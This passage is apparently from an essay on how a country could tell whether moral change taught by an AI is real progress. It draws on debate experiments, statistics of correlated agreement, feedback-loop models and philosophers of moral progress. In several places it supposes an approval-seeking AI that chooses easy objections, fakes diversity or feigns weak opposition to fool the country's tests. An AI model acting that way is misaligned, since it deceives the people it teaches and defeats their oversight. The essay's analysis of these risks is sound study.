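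Carro and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate between two copies of the same AI model and then answered the question debated. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each question had two possible answers, so people who lost faith in their first answer and guessed would have reached 50%, and the debate group's gain beyond that is small. Accuracy after the debate reached 62.5% when the researchers combined separate answers into group votes, and 65.3% when they gave more weight to the votes of more confident people. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further.

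Having AI models judge the debates would be cheaper, but Carro and colleagues found that weaker models gained little accuracy in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that endorsing wrong answers made up at least 70% of AI judges' errors in 14 of the 20 conditions it reviewed. More argument can partly compensate for a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training with a weakened AI judge and one more rebuttal produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge.

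Human judges also respond to how debaters talk. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. When the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit common biases, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. They used only rewrites that had moved at least one AI judge, so this figure may overstate the effect of ordinary slanted rhetoric. Only 30% of participants could say which side had the slanted speeches.

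The order of speaking may matter even more. Participants in the same experiment were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Part of this gap may come from the stories themselves, because there were only four, and the truthful side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. In an experiment on moral questions, described below, an AI judge instead favoured whoever spoke last. The country could run every debate in both orders and see whether the verdict changes.

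### When nobody has the answer

In each of the experiments with human judges, the researchers knew the right answer. On moral questions, nobody can look it up.

Judges can still check some parts of a moral argument. A debater can show them that a forecast about forests is wrong, or that someone's views are inconsistent. Someone who wants to stop foxes from killing ducklings because of the pain it causes may have to say whether anyone should stop ducklings from eating snails. But if the debate depends on whether a wolf's way of life has value apart from how the wolf feels, the judges can consult only their own sense of what matters, which the AI helped to form.

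If the right values are those people would reach after ideal reflection, then hearing the best objections is part of what makes a view right, and debate doesn't need to be checked against an independent standard of correctness. But the conclusion people reach may still depend on who speaks last, and someone has to decide which order of speakers counts as ideal.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested debate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They first asked four AI models for their views, repeating and rewording the questions to see whether the answers were stable. The models then debated each other in front of an AI judge, and were more persuasive when arguing for what they believed. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the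 result supports that premise only if lying means arguing against one's own belief. As they point out, a debater who believes a falsehood could defend it just as well as an opponent defends the truth.

If both debaters come from the same training and share the same moral error, only the one assigned to defend the error believes what it is saying, so any persuasive advantage that comes from belief goes to the wrong side. The debater defending the truth may also never mention the best objection, because it thinks that objection is confused.

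The judge's own views probably also mattered. In both debate formats, its verdict on a given question stayed the same about 85% of the time when the debaters changed. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that the rules can also influence the outcome when groups of AI models discuss moral dilemmas. A debate over redesign would therefore need judges with a range of starting views and several sets of rules before anyone could rely much on its verdict.

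### Three suppliers of objections

The wild-animal country could get its objections from people, from the governing AI or from a rival AI.

If people are to supply the objections, the holdouts should be asked first, as Mill would recommend, because they believe what they say. They are also the people most likely to expose an AI's honest mistake. But they may not have found the decisive objection, or may be unable to put it well, and schools may have spent years teaching pupils to answer the objections they do have. McGuire's results suggest that the holdouts should write new objections and keep them secret until the test. Even then, pupils who have heard both the case for redesign and answers to older objections will probably have some resistance to the new ones. The replies need limits too, because if a retired forester raises an objection and the governing AI answers it, citizens may compare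 the speakers' skill more than their positions.

The governing AI could probably write better objections than the forester, and an honest AI would try to. It might find the flaw in its own view while searching, and then it would presumably change the lessons. But it would leave out objections it considers confused, and if it is mistaken about redesign, the decisive objection may well be among them. An approval-seeking AI would choose objections that sound serious but are easy to answer. McGuire gave his students almost exactly this treatment, so taking the test would make citizens harder to persuade the next time someone objected.

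A rival AI, trained elsewhere and rewarded for changing citizens' minds, would have a strong incentive to find the objection that the governing AI left out, but also to use misleading ones. In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser talked people out of half of their correct answers, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges became less accurate as the single adviser became stronger. So the country should let the governing AI reply to the rival in a debate with equal time and alternating order. The rival also has to differ enough from the governing AI that it doesn't share its moral error, which is hard to establish if the two learned from much of the same writing.

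Suppose the rival is different enough to have a 90% chance of finding the argument that would expose a mistake. The audience still learned from the governing AI what a good argument about animals sounds like. If they would recognise the decisive objection only 30% of the time, the test's discriminating power is about 1.4, and a pass raises the probability of progress from 0.5 to 0.58. A rival that was certain to find the argument would raise the discriminating power only to 1.43, so the country would gain more by choosing a different audience. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, people who started out unsure were much better at giving up wrong answers while keeping right ones, so the citizens most worth testing may be those who favour redesign but have doubts about it.

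## Convergence from different starting points

Another test also depends on people's starting views. A change counts as progress if people who began with different moral views end up agreeing on it. Suppose that cattle ranchers, Buddhist monks and city vegetarians held quite different views of wild animals in the first year, and that by the thirtieth most people in all three groups want to redesign ecosystems. Their upbringings had so little in common that upbringing can't easily explain the agreement, so perhaps they have all noticed the same thing.

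### Why agreement can be evidence

If two witnesses who have never met report the same number plate, the police will usually believe them, because two people who misread a plate are unlikely to misread it the same way. Suppose each witness is wrong half the time and then names one of a thousand wrong plates at random. They will both be right a quarter of the time, and will agree on a wrong plate about once in 4,000 cases. Agreement on a moral question is usually weaker evidence. "Should people redesign ecosystems?" has only two answers, so two people who guess will agree half the time. Agreement between the ranchers and the monks would be stronger evidence if they separately arrived at the same detailed scheme, including which parasites to spare.

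In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith holds that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would all converge on the same wants. If they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts of the kind we think we are arguing about. He can't show that they would converge, but he finds some support in the fact that moral argument has tended to bring people to agree, as it did on slavery.

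Michael Huemer's *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016) argues that liberal values are correct and that people have gradually been discovering this. Its evidence is that, over several centuries, many cultures have come to accept the moral equality of persons and to reject slavery, torture and conquest. Huemer thinks biological evolution is too slow to explain this change, and that the peculiarities of any one culture can't explain why so many moved in the same direction.

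His argument is weaker if something other than the truth led all these cultures to the same view. Many of them were growing richer, and they traded, read each other's books and conquered each other. The British navy spent much of the nineteenth century stopping other countries' slave ships. None of this counts against abolition, but if a country gave up the slave trade because it was forced to, its decision isn't independent evidence that the trade was wrong. In the wild-animal country, the AI likewise influences every classroom.

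### Reflection can end in different places

Smith's claim is about fully rational people, and we have none to observe, so we would have to imagine what ordinary people would conclude if they reflected well. But the same person may reach different conclusions through equally reasonable ways of reflecting.

A shepherd sets aside a year to think about redesign. If she spends the spring among newborn lambs and then reads the research on animal pain, she may think it describes what she saw and come to favour redesign. If she reads the research first, she may go out on the hill and notice mainly how much of a ewe's life the research leaves out. She has the same experiences and information by December in both cases, but the order may lead her to opposite views.

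She may also be torn about which order seems best to her now, and her opinions about how to think can be as mistaken as her opinions about wolves. Picking the order she would approve of after reflecting might not settle the choice, because each order could produce someone who approves of it, as we saw with the lives that vote on which lives should count. Knowing all the facts wouldn't be enough either. If she cares about both an animal's fear and its wildness, she could know every fact and still not know how much of one to trade for the other. And someone who did know everything would be so unlike her that she might reasonably wonder why she should trust their judgment.

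If reflection can lead to different conclusions, a shared curriculum can create agreement simply by teaching everyone the same material in the same order. An AI that teaches every child the research on pain before their first school trip to a forest might lead ranchers' children and monks' children to the same view, when the reverse order would have led them all to a different one. The AI need not have intended this, since every syllabus has to put some topic first.

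Ways of reflecting that lead to different conclusions about wolves may still lead to the same conclusions about much else. It is hard to think of one that would lead many people to favour burning down forests for entertainment. If almost any way of reflecting would lead the shepherd to favour redesign, she has a good reason to favour it, even though no way of reflecting is the correct one. So a country that looks for convergence should vary how people reflect as well as where they start.

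### One teacher, a thousand communities

If a country's citizens start with different moral views and converge after the same AI teaches them, their agreement is weak evidence of moral progress. Similarly, two witnesses who both got a number plate from the same bystander are hardly better than one. A standard formula from statistics shows how serious this problem is.

Suppose a thousand communities each estimate how much weight a vole's suffering should get. Each community's error has two parts, one that it picked up from the AI and one of its own. Averaging the estimates cancels most of the communities' own errors, since some will be too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the error from the AI, because every community has the same one.

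Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two communities. In this example, ρ is the share of the variation in their errors that comes from the AI. If the errors are equally large and equally correlated, the average of *n* estimates is as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This follows from the variance of an average, which is σ²/*n* for independent errors of variance σ² and σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* for correlated ones. If half of the variation comes from the AI, ρ is 0.5, and a thousand communities are worth 1,000/500.5, or about two.

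| Correlation of errors | Independent communities that 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 |

Adding more communities barely helps, because the effective number of independent communities can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, a million communities provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

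The formula applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no verdicts. But suppose that each independent community that accepts a view doubles the odds that the view is right. Ten such communities would multiply the odds by 1,024. A thousand communities that count as only two independent ones would multiply the odds by 4, which raises the probability of progress from 0.5 to 0.8.

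The country can't work out ρ from how often its communities agree, because communities that are all correct also agree. It would need to know how often they are wrong together, which requires knowing the right answers. Even without the AI, ρ would not be zero, since people everywhere probably find it easier to pity a fawn than a tapeworm.

If the AI is honestly mistaken, ρ depends on how closely people follow its lessons. An approval-seeking AI might teach ranchers and monks different lessons, and an inspector could mistake the variety for independence. But if the AI keeps adjusting each lesson until the listeners agree, their agreement shows only that the adjustments worked.

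### A teacher that learns from its pupils

An AI can also create false agreement without starting from an error of its own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a loop in which an AI learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from them again. Suppose a farmer who slightly favours redesign tells the AI so. The AI counts his view along with everyone else's and tells him that redesign looks like a good idea. He takes this as a second opinion, though it is partly his own, and grows more confident. The AI then counts his new confidence as fresh evidence.

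The mathematical model has *N* members, one of whom is the AI, who all estimate the same unknown quantity and keep making new, noisy observations. People hear from the AI but not from each other. The AI gives each person's reported belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight λ₂. Each time beliefs go from the people to the AI and back, the weight of the old evidence is multiplied by about (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is less than 1, the old evidence loses weight, new observations gradually outweigh it, and everyone converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the old evidence gains weight faster than new observations can correct it, and the group is certain to settle on a falsehood. In simulations with the product at 0.9, the group's beliefs approached the true value. At 1.1, the group settled confidently on a wrong value in all fifteen runs.

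With a hundred people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are above 0.1. In a country of millions, much smaller weights would be enough. But this result depends on the AI adding up people's views as though each were separate evidence. If it averaged them instead, giving each person a weight of 1/(*N* − 1), the product would be λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI's reports more than their own beliefs, which is easier to imagine of schoolchildren than of experienced adults.

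Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in words, with a hundred copies of a small language model playing members of the public and another playing a trusted authority that secretly got its opinions from them. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline would be good for future generations. On every topic, the group lost most of its variety of opinion and ended up near one extreme. The simulated people were told how far to trust the authority, received no new evidence about the world, and were all the same model, so they probably converged more easily than a hundred real people would.

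The paper's evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between people and versions of ChatGPT, to measure how varied users' messages were when they touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures, though only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an indirect guide to their values, since someone can ask about abortion often without changing their mind about it.

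### Assistants with a developer's values

The loop assumes a single AI that everyone consults. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) instead gives each person an assistant that tries to serve that person's own values. It simulates a thousand people, representing each person's values as a position in a 60-dimensional space. Four things shift that position at each step: random exploration, the views of neighbours, feedback from a changing social environment, and the assistant. The assistant pulls the person towards its estimate of their values, which is always somewhat out of date.

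The main result is that such assistants make people's values lag further behind a steadily changing environment. The lag is 1 + α/λ times what it would be without an assistant, where α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the user. Both are 0.1 by default, so the lag doubles. Groups become more alike in this model because of their neighbours, not the assistants. In a stable environment, the assistant stops pulling once its picture of the user catches up, which it eventually does.

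This changes when Tomašev and colleagues add values chosen by the developer, which every assistant shares. Suppose two groups have no contact with each other, their circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values influence each assistant as strongly as its user's do. With the default settings, the paper's equations put the groups at +0.5 and −0.5 if the developer's values are at 0, and at +1 and 0 if the developer's values are at +1. The distance between the groups halves in both cases, as it would wherever the developer's values were. Someone who saw only that the groups had moved closer together would therefore learn nothing about whether the developer was right.

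The model shows what follows from its assumptions and contains no data about people. Everyone in it has an assistant, all the assistants work alike, and adapting to the environment is right by definition, even if the environment is becoming crueller. Nobody is born or dies, so Tomašev and colleagues consider the model a reasonable approximation only within a generation. In the wild-animal country, though, much of the change came from one generation replacing another.

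### Whether AI use makes people more alike

Most experiments with people have been about writing. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises earlier research in which ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but less varied as a group. If many writers get the same good suggestion, it improves all their stories in the same way.

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested whether a second AI prevents this. They had 247 people write two short essays on topics such as what students should learn at school. Some wrote alone, some had feedback from either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had feedback from both at once, with each assistant in a different role. The researchers extracted the main ideas from each essay and measured how similar they were across writers. Average similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 for those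 with one assistant, and 0.737 for those with two.

So people's ideas became slightly more alike with one assistant, but apparently not with two. However, the difference between one and two fell just short of statistical significance (p = .065). The two assistants also had different roles, and in some essays one of them raised counterarguments, so the variety may have come from the roles rather than from using two models. The essays took about five minutes, with help on the screen, and Kumar and colleagues didn't ask whether anyone still held those ideas the next day.

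AI use doesn't always reduce the variety of opinions around people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial political topics in small groups while an AI suggested messages. Participants' use of the suggestions was not significantly related to changes in the spread of opinion around them. However, the AI was helping them talk to each other, not teaching them.

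Communities that keep to themselves may be especially easy for an outside AI to influence. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports simulations in which a neutral AI had more influence on groups of like-minded people than on mixed groups, possibly because only the AI offered a different perspective. If real communities behave this way, the convergence test has a problem, because the firm, shared outlook that makes the ranchers and the monks each seem like a good test case could also leave them with nobody to argue with the AI.

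These studies give some reason to expect that a shared AI will make people more alike, but we can't tell from them how large ρ would be after thirty years of schooling.

### Several teachers

An obvious fix is to divide the schools among several AIs built by different organisations. Suppose five AIs each teach two hundred of the thousand communities, and half of the variation in each community's errors still comes from its teacher. If the five teachers' errors are independent, the thousand communities provide as much evidence as about ten independent ones, instead of two. If the teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, that number falls to about 3.3. The benefit therefore depends mostly on whether the AIs make different mistakes. Separate companies can easily build AIs that make the same mistakes, because they train them on much of the same writing and often with similar methods.

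AI systems may also be trained on each other's output. In another version of their model, Tomašev and colleagues let two people's assistants learn from each other, though the people never met. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they converged, but a lasting gap remained between each assistant's picture of its user's values and the user's actual values.

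In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five current models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models gave the same usual verdict in 79 scenarios. Overall agreement was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. On the other 21 scenarios, agreement was 0.08. It rose to 0.23 when the models reasoned before answering, though the rise could be due to chance.

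The figure is low partly because Madur picked those 21 scenarios for the disagreement they produced among the models. He also wrote all the scenarios himself, and nobody checked them against a panel of ethicists. Still, moral philosophers also dispute many of the cases that divided the models, and they would presumably dispute redesigning ecosystems too. This is moderately good news for a country that wants several teachers, because five copies of one mind would have agreed even about the hard cases.

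The 79 easy cases are harder to interpret. The models may agree because the answers are obvious, or because they all learned them from the same books. The reasons they give may help a little. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that leading models closely match the majority of human judges on ethical verdicts, but they cite different moral considerations than people do, and they resemble each other more than they resemble people. That suggests their reasoning has a common source, even where their verdicts match those of most people.

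*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies give systematically different weight to concerns such as loyalty. For all the major companies, larger and more capable models also differed more from the human answers. The samples were small, and distance from human answers doesn't show whether the models are diverging from each other or shifting in the same direction, which a country choosing five AI teachers would want to know.

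It would also have to decide who gets which teacher. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people talked with AI assistants that took on particular opinions. People preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive. If communities could choose, the ranchers would probably pick an AI that liked ranching. This would preserve some disagreement and make any later agreement more surprising. But it would also reward AIs for telling their pupils what they already think, which could easily turn all five AIs into approval-seekers.

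### Agreement the teacher can't explain

Convergence is much better evidence when the teachers disagree. Suppose six districts have an AI that favours redesign and six have one that opposes it, and each AI teaches what it sincerely believes. After thirty years, support has risen from 15% to 80% in the first group and from 15% to 75% in the second. The AIs' views might explain the five-point gap, but not the large rise in both groups.

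Something else that all twelve districts share might explain the convergence. Perhaps both AIs taught children that suffering matters more than anything else in a forest, and differed only over whether redesign would work. Children taught by the sceptical AI would then have needed only one encouraging field trial to change their minds. So the country has to check that the two AIs disagree about values and not just about ecology. It also has to check that the districts haven't been learning from each other. If children in the second six districts watched the first six's documentaries every evening, for example, they weren't learning only from the sceptical AI.

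A country with only one AI can look for agreement that goes against what the AI teaches. Suppose the AI favours redesigning wolves, but ranchers, monks and city vegetarians all conclude, by different arguments, that wolves should be left alone. They can't have reached that conclusion by trusting the AI. The conclusion might still be mistaken, since people sometimes reject a view because of who holds it, and three groups who resent the same AI may well converge for that reason. To test for this, we could ask whether they also reject what the AI says about vaccines.

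Suppose, to use invented figures, that people adopt a moral change against the AI's advice in 20% of cases where it would be an improvement and in 4% of cases where it wouldn't. Adoption would then raise the probability that a change is progress from 0.5 to 0.83. As with the untaught judges, if people didn't adopt a change, that would be only weak evidence against it, because they wouldn't adopt most improvements either.

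An honestly mistaken AI doesn't spoil this test, because it keeps arguing for what it believes. An approval-seeking AI could spoil it once the country announced that it trusted views people had reached against the AI's advice. The AI could claim to oppose redesign, argue weakly against it, and let its pupils refute those arguments. The country would therefore need a record of what the AI recommended before the announcement, and would have to judge the AI's position by which way its lessons moved people.

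## Judging a change by the errors it corrects

The tests so far concern how people came to hold a view and who agrees with it. Another test is whether the change corrected a mistake. For centuries doctors bled patients who had fevers. We call stopping progress because bleeding weakened people, and we can also explain why good doctors believed in it. Most fevers pass anyway, so most patients got better after losing blood. If a moral change corrects a mistake as clearly as that, it may not matter much whether people learned it from an AI or from another person.

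### Four accounts of a corrected error

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *Explanation and Practical Reason* that we can often compare two moral views by looking at the move from one to the other, even when the two sides share no standard that would settle their dispute. The move is a gain if people who have made it can explain where the earlier view went wrong, and if nobody could give an equally plausible account of moving back.

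His model is the history of physics. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing keeps moving unless something pushes it, so they looked for what pushed a cannonball after it left the cannon, and never found it. Later physicists held that steady motion needs no push, which explained both why the cannonball kept moving and why the Aristotelians' long search had failed. The Aristotelians could not explain nearly as well why the new physics was so successful.

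Taylor finds something similar in attitudes to punishment. Crowds in the eighteenth century watched executioners torture criminals to death. They counted pain as bad, but they thought that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the universe and that only terrible suffering could restore it. Once people gave up that picture of the universe, the suffering no longer served a purpose that could outweigh it. Someone who held the old view could follow this argument because it starts from their own belief that pain is bad. Taylor doesn't claim that this was the only reason attitudes changed, and he admits that some cultures may have too little in common for such an argument to work.

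In other cases, he thinks, we can see directly that a change removed an error. A shepherd might assume that a silent ewe is comfortable and then learn that sheep hide their pain. We don't need a theory of animal welfare to see that the shepherd has cleared up a confusion.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher sees morality as a "social technology" that our ancestors invented because people have limited sympathy for one another, as Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* explains. In his view, societies make moral progress by changing their practices to overcome the problems that trouble them, rather than by discovering truths that hold whatever anyone thinks. He argues that to find those problems and justify solutions, people should hold conversations that include the perspective of everyone affected, even future generations, and open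 themselves to each other's needs and feelings. The bookseller Akademika, describing Kitcher's lectures on this view, adds that participants should look for actions that everyone can tolerate.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell concentrate on inclusion in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), though they recognise other kinds of progress. On their account, people make progress when they stop denying moral standing to those who were entitled to it all along. They explain the earlier exclusion partly by evolution. Humans readily shut out strangers who seem to bring disease, violence or competition for food, and become more inclusive when life is safe. Leaders can therefore keep a group out by making it look dangerous.

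Elizabeth Anderson's *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014) argues that people with power over others tend to confuse what is right with what suits them. Argument alone rarely corrects this bias, because the powerful also judge the arguments. It usually takes pressure from the people they mistreat, through petitions, boycotts or revolt. If a change came about because somebody exposed and corrected this kind of bias, we have some reason to think it was progress.

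### The abolition of slavery

Abolition counts as progress on all four accounts, but for different reasons.

To apply Taylor's account, we look for something slaveholders already accepted. Most agreed that it was wrong to treat human beings like cattle. They defended slavery by claiming that the people they enslaved were childlike, or content, or better off than they would be in freedom. But they had trouble explaining why so many supposedly contented people ran away, just as the Aristotelians had trouble explaining the cannonball. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in Louisiana, proposed that those who fled had a disease, which he named drapetomania.

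Abolitionists could explain why enslaved people fled without calling it a disease. They could also explain why slaveholders believed what they did, since slaveholders' incomes depended on it and people they could whip seldom contradicted them. Slaveholders explained abolitionists' views by calling them fanatics who had never seen a plantation, but that explanation didn't fit Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland.

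Abolition is one of Kitcher's main examples, although it fell well short of his method in practice. No enslaved person took part when the British Parliament debated the Slavery Abolition Act of 1833. The Act gave slaveholders £20 million in compensation and the people they had enslaved nothing. It also made most of those people keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices", largely without pay. Justice Everywhere reports that Kitcher thinks abolition was needlessly slow and unsteady, and that his method would have sped it up. A philosopher who commented on his lectures replies that much moral progress has come from power rather than conversation. It is also hard to see what slaveholders and the people they enslaved could both have tolerated.

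Anderson's account allows force a larger role. In 1831 tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica rose against their owners. The revolt was also evidence in the argument over slavery, because after it people in Britain found it much harder to believe that enslaved people there were content.

The accounts lead to different conclusions if we change the history. Suppose that the price of sugar had collapsed and, to save money on food, planters had freed everyone they had enslaved. That would have solved the worst of the problem and given people a standing they were entitled to, so it counts as an improvement if we look only at inclusion or at problems solved. But the planters would have corrected no error and overcome no bias, and they would probably have enslaved people again when the price recovered.

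### Redesign by the same standards

Supporters of redesigning ecosystems can tell a story much like Taylor's about punishment. They can say that people always thought pain was bad but believed that the pain of wild animals served the balance of nature. Ecologists have largely given up the idea that nature keeps itself in balance, so on this account nothing is left to outweigh the pain.

This ought to trouble anyone who opposed redesign because they trusted the balance of nature. But in the first-year records imagined earlier, 35 of every 100 adults thought that wolves should go on living as wolves whatever the effects, and ecologists haven't refuted that. Those adults can say that their opponents grew up on films of dying fawns and so learned to see every forest as a place of suffering that needs treatment. Each side can explain the other's mistake, and neither explanation is obviously better.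 A successful trial wouldn't settle this dispute the way the success of the new physics settled the earlier one, because these opponents never denied that the AI could redesign a valley.

Kitcher's method requires a conversation among those affected, and the animals can't take part. People could represent them, as he wants people to represent future generations, but the wolf's representative would presumably disagree with the vole's. The country might well ask the AI to represent both, since it knows the most about them.

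Inclusion can't settle whether redesign is progress. People who ignored wild animals now care what happens to them, which looks like progress, but the holdouts may care about wolves just as much and think that caring means leaving them alone. We can't tell which side has corrected a mistaken exclusion without knowing what people owe wild animals, which is what the country is trying to find out.

Anderson's account differs again, because it gives reason to suspect both views of bias. People who farm, hunt or pay taxes had an interest in not thinking about animal suffering, so the old view may have been biased. But by the thirtieth year the AI is the most powerful party in the country, and the view it teaches would put every forest under its management. An honest AI may have no wish to manage forests and may be free of this bias, but its belief that it is unbiased would not show that it is,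 since the planters also thought that their beliefs had nothing to do with their interests.

### A graph of wiser values

AI researchers have tried to turn the idea of corrected error into a procedure. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) takes from Taylor the idea that people can recognise a gain in moral understanding without agreeing on an ultimate standard. Under the paper's definition, someone considers a new value wiser than an old one in a given context if, after learning to choose by the new one, they no longer need the old one. The new value may, for example, clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

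They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a chatbot might get. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to in answering, and summed this up as a "values card". If someone began with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", GPT-4 would ask about choices they had made themselves. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

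GPT-4 also wrote stories about imaginary people who had moved from one of these values to another. Each participant read three stories and judged whether the person in each had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a method devised to rank web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if many other arrows point to the value it comes from.

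Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well. After seeing their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, 89% thought theirs had ended up in a fair place. The arrows formed only one small loop, so people's judgements of which values were wiser were nearly always consistent with each other.

Klingefjord and colleagues also looked for signs that the graph reflects expertise. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and their most common value was "Informed Autonomy". As more people gave their judgements, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

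The weak point is the stories, because the researchers designed GPT-4's instructions to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. By Taylor's standard, the story of a change must be convincing and the story of the opposite change unconvincing. If both are convincing, a majority's verdict may reflect the skill of the writer. The method also depends on a majority of present-day Americans being able to recognise an improvement when they read about one, which a majority of white Virginians in 1800 might not have been able to do.

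This matters for a governing AI because Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could propose new values and arrows for people to check. They have some grounds for this hope. When other people had judged a value wiser than a participant's own, the participant usually accepted its placement. But people would again be judging the AI's lesson by the AI's account of what the lesson corrected. At the time of the paper, the group was training a model on a larger graph and didn't yet know whether people would prefer that model.

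### Learning from nine centuries of text

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues look to history in *ProgressGym* (2024) instead of asking living people. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that learn how moral progress works. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to train language models for each of nine centuries. These models stand in for the people of the time. The researchers used thousands of questions to score each model on 19 dimensions, such as how strongly its answers favor loyalty or keeping promises.

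An AI can then try to keep up with values as they change from century to century, predict the values of later centuries, or interact with a model of people whose values it also influences. Qiu and Zhang's team compared AIs that only followed current values with AIs that extended past trends. They tried two ways of extending the trends, and the simpler one never performed best.

| Task | Highest possible score | Best score from following | Best score from extending trends |
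|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Predicting | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 |
| Influencing each other | 45 | 38.6 | 39.0 |

The two approaches did about equally well, and Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Several runs failed because training had damaged the AI's ability to follow instructions. The stand-ins are also imperfect, because they began as a modern model that further training on old texts only partly changed, and nearly all of those texts are in English.

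The researchers describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. But in the prediction and mutual-influence tasks, a model scores higher for resembling later centuries than earlier ones. With nine centuries, the published formula gives a model that matches only the last century nine times the score of one that matches only the first. This makes sense if later values are better, but if people's values got worse in some century, a model would still score points for anticipating the decline. The 19 dimensions also come from present-day questionnaires.

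Qiu and colleagues also point out that extending a trend can't produce a new moral idea. An AI in 1700 might have predicted slightly more sympathy for enslaved people without ever concluding that nobody may own a person. The AI in the wild-animal country would also risk making its own prediction come true if it noticed growing sympathy for animals, predicted that most people would support redesign, and began to teach that view. This would resemble the feedback loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, a later paper with the same first author.

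### Progress as the winners see it

Any account of progress that depends on what a change achieved faces an old objection. We judge past changes by our current values, which those changes gave us, so history will look like progress whatever happened.

This would be true even if people's values changed at random. Suppose a society answers many yes-or-no moral questions, and each generation has a 10% chance of changing each answer. On average, the society's answers *t* generations apart will agree on a fraction (1 + 0.8ᵗ)/2 of the questions.

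| Generations before the present | Agreement with present answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 2 | 82% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 100% |

People looking back would see their ancestors making steady if clumsy progress towards the truth, while people ten generations ago, if they could look forward, would see an equally steady decline.

Real people from the past might well see a decline too. A visitor from 1700 might find us cowardly for letting courts deal with insults to our honour, and cold for rarely seeing our second cousins. We tend not to count these changes as moral losses, because we no longer care much about what we lost.

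In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that the popular picture of an expanding circle of moral concern depends on counting what people have added to the circle and forgetting what they have removed. Gods, ancestors and sacred places once had strong claims on people and now have almost none.

The economist Robin Hanson has a more practical worry, which he calls cultural drift. He argues that the world once had many separate cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or copy their neighbours. Now much of the world shares one culture that changes quickly, and there are few rivals to show where it has gone wrong. He takes falling birth rates as a sign that it has. A culture's ability to last may not be the right measure of its morals, but his point about rivals applies more strongly to a country in which a single AI teaches everyone.

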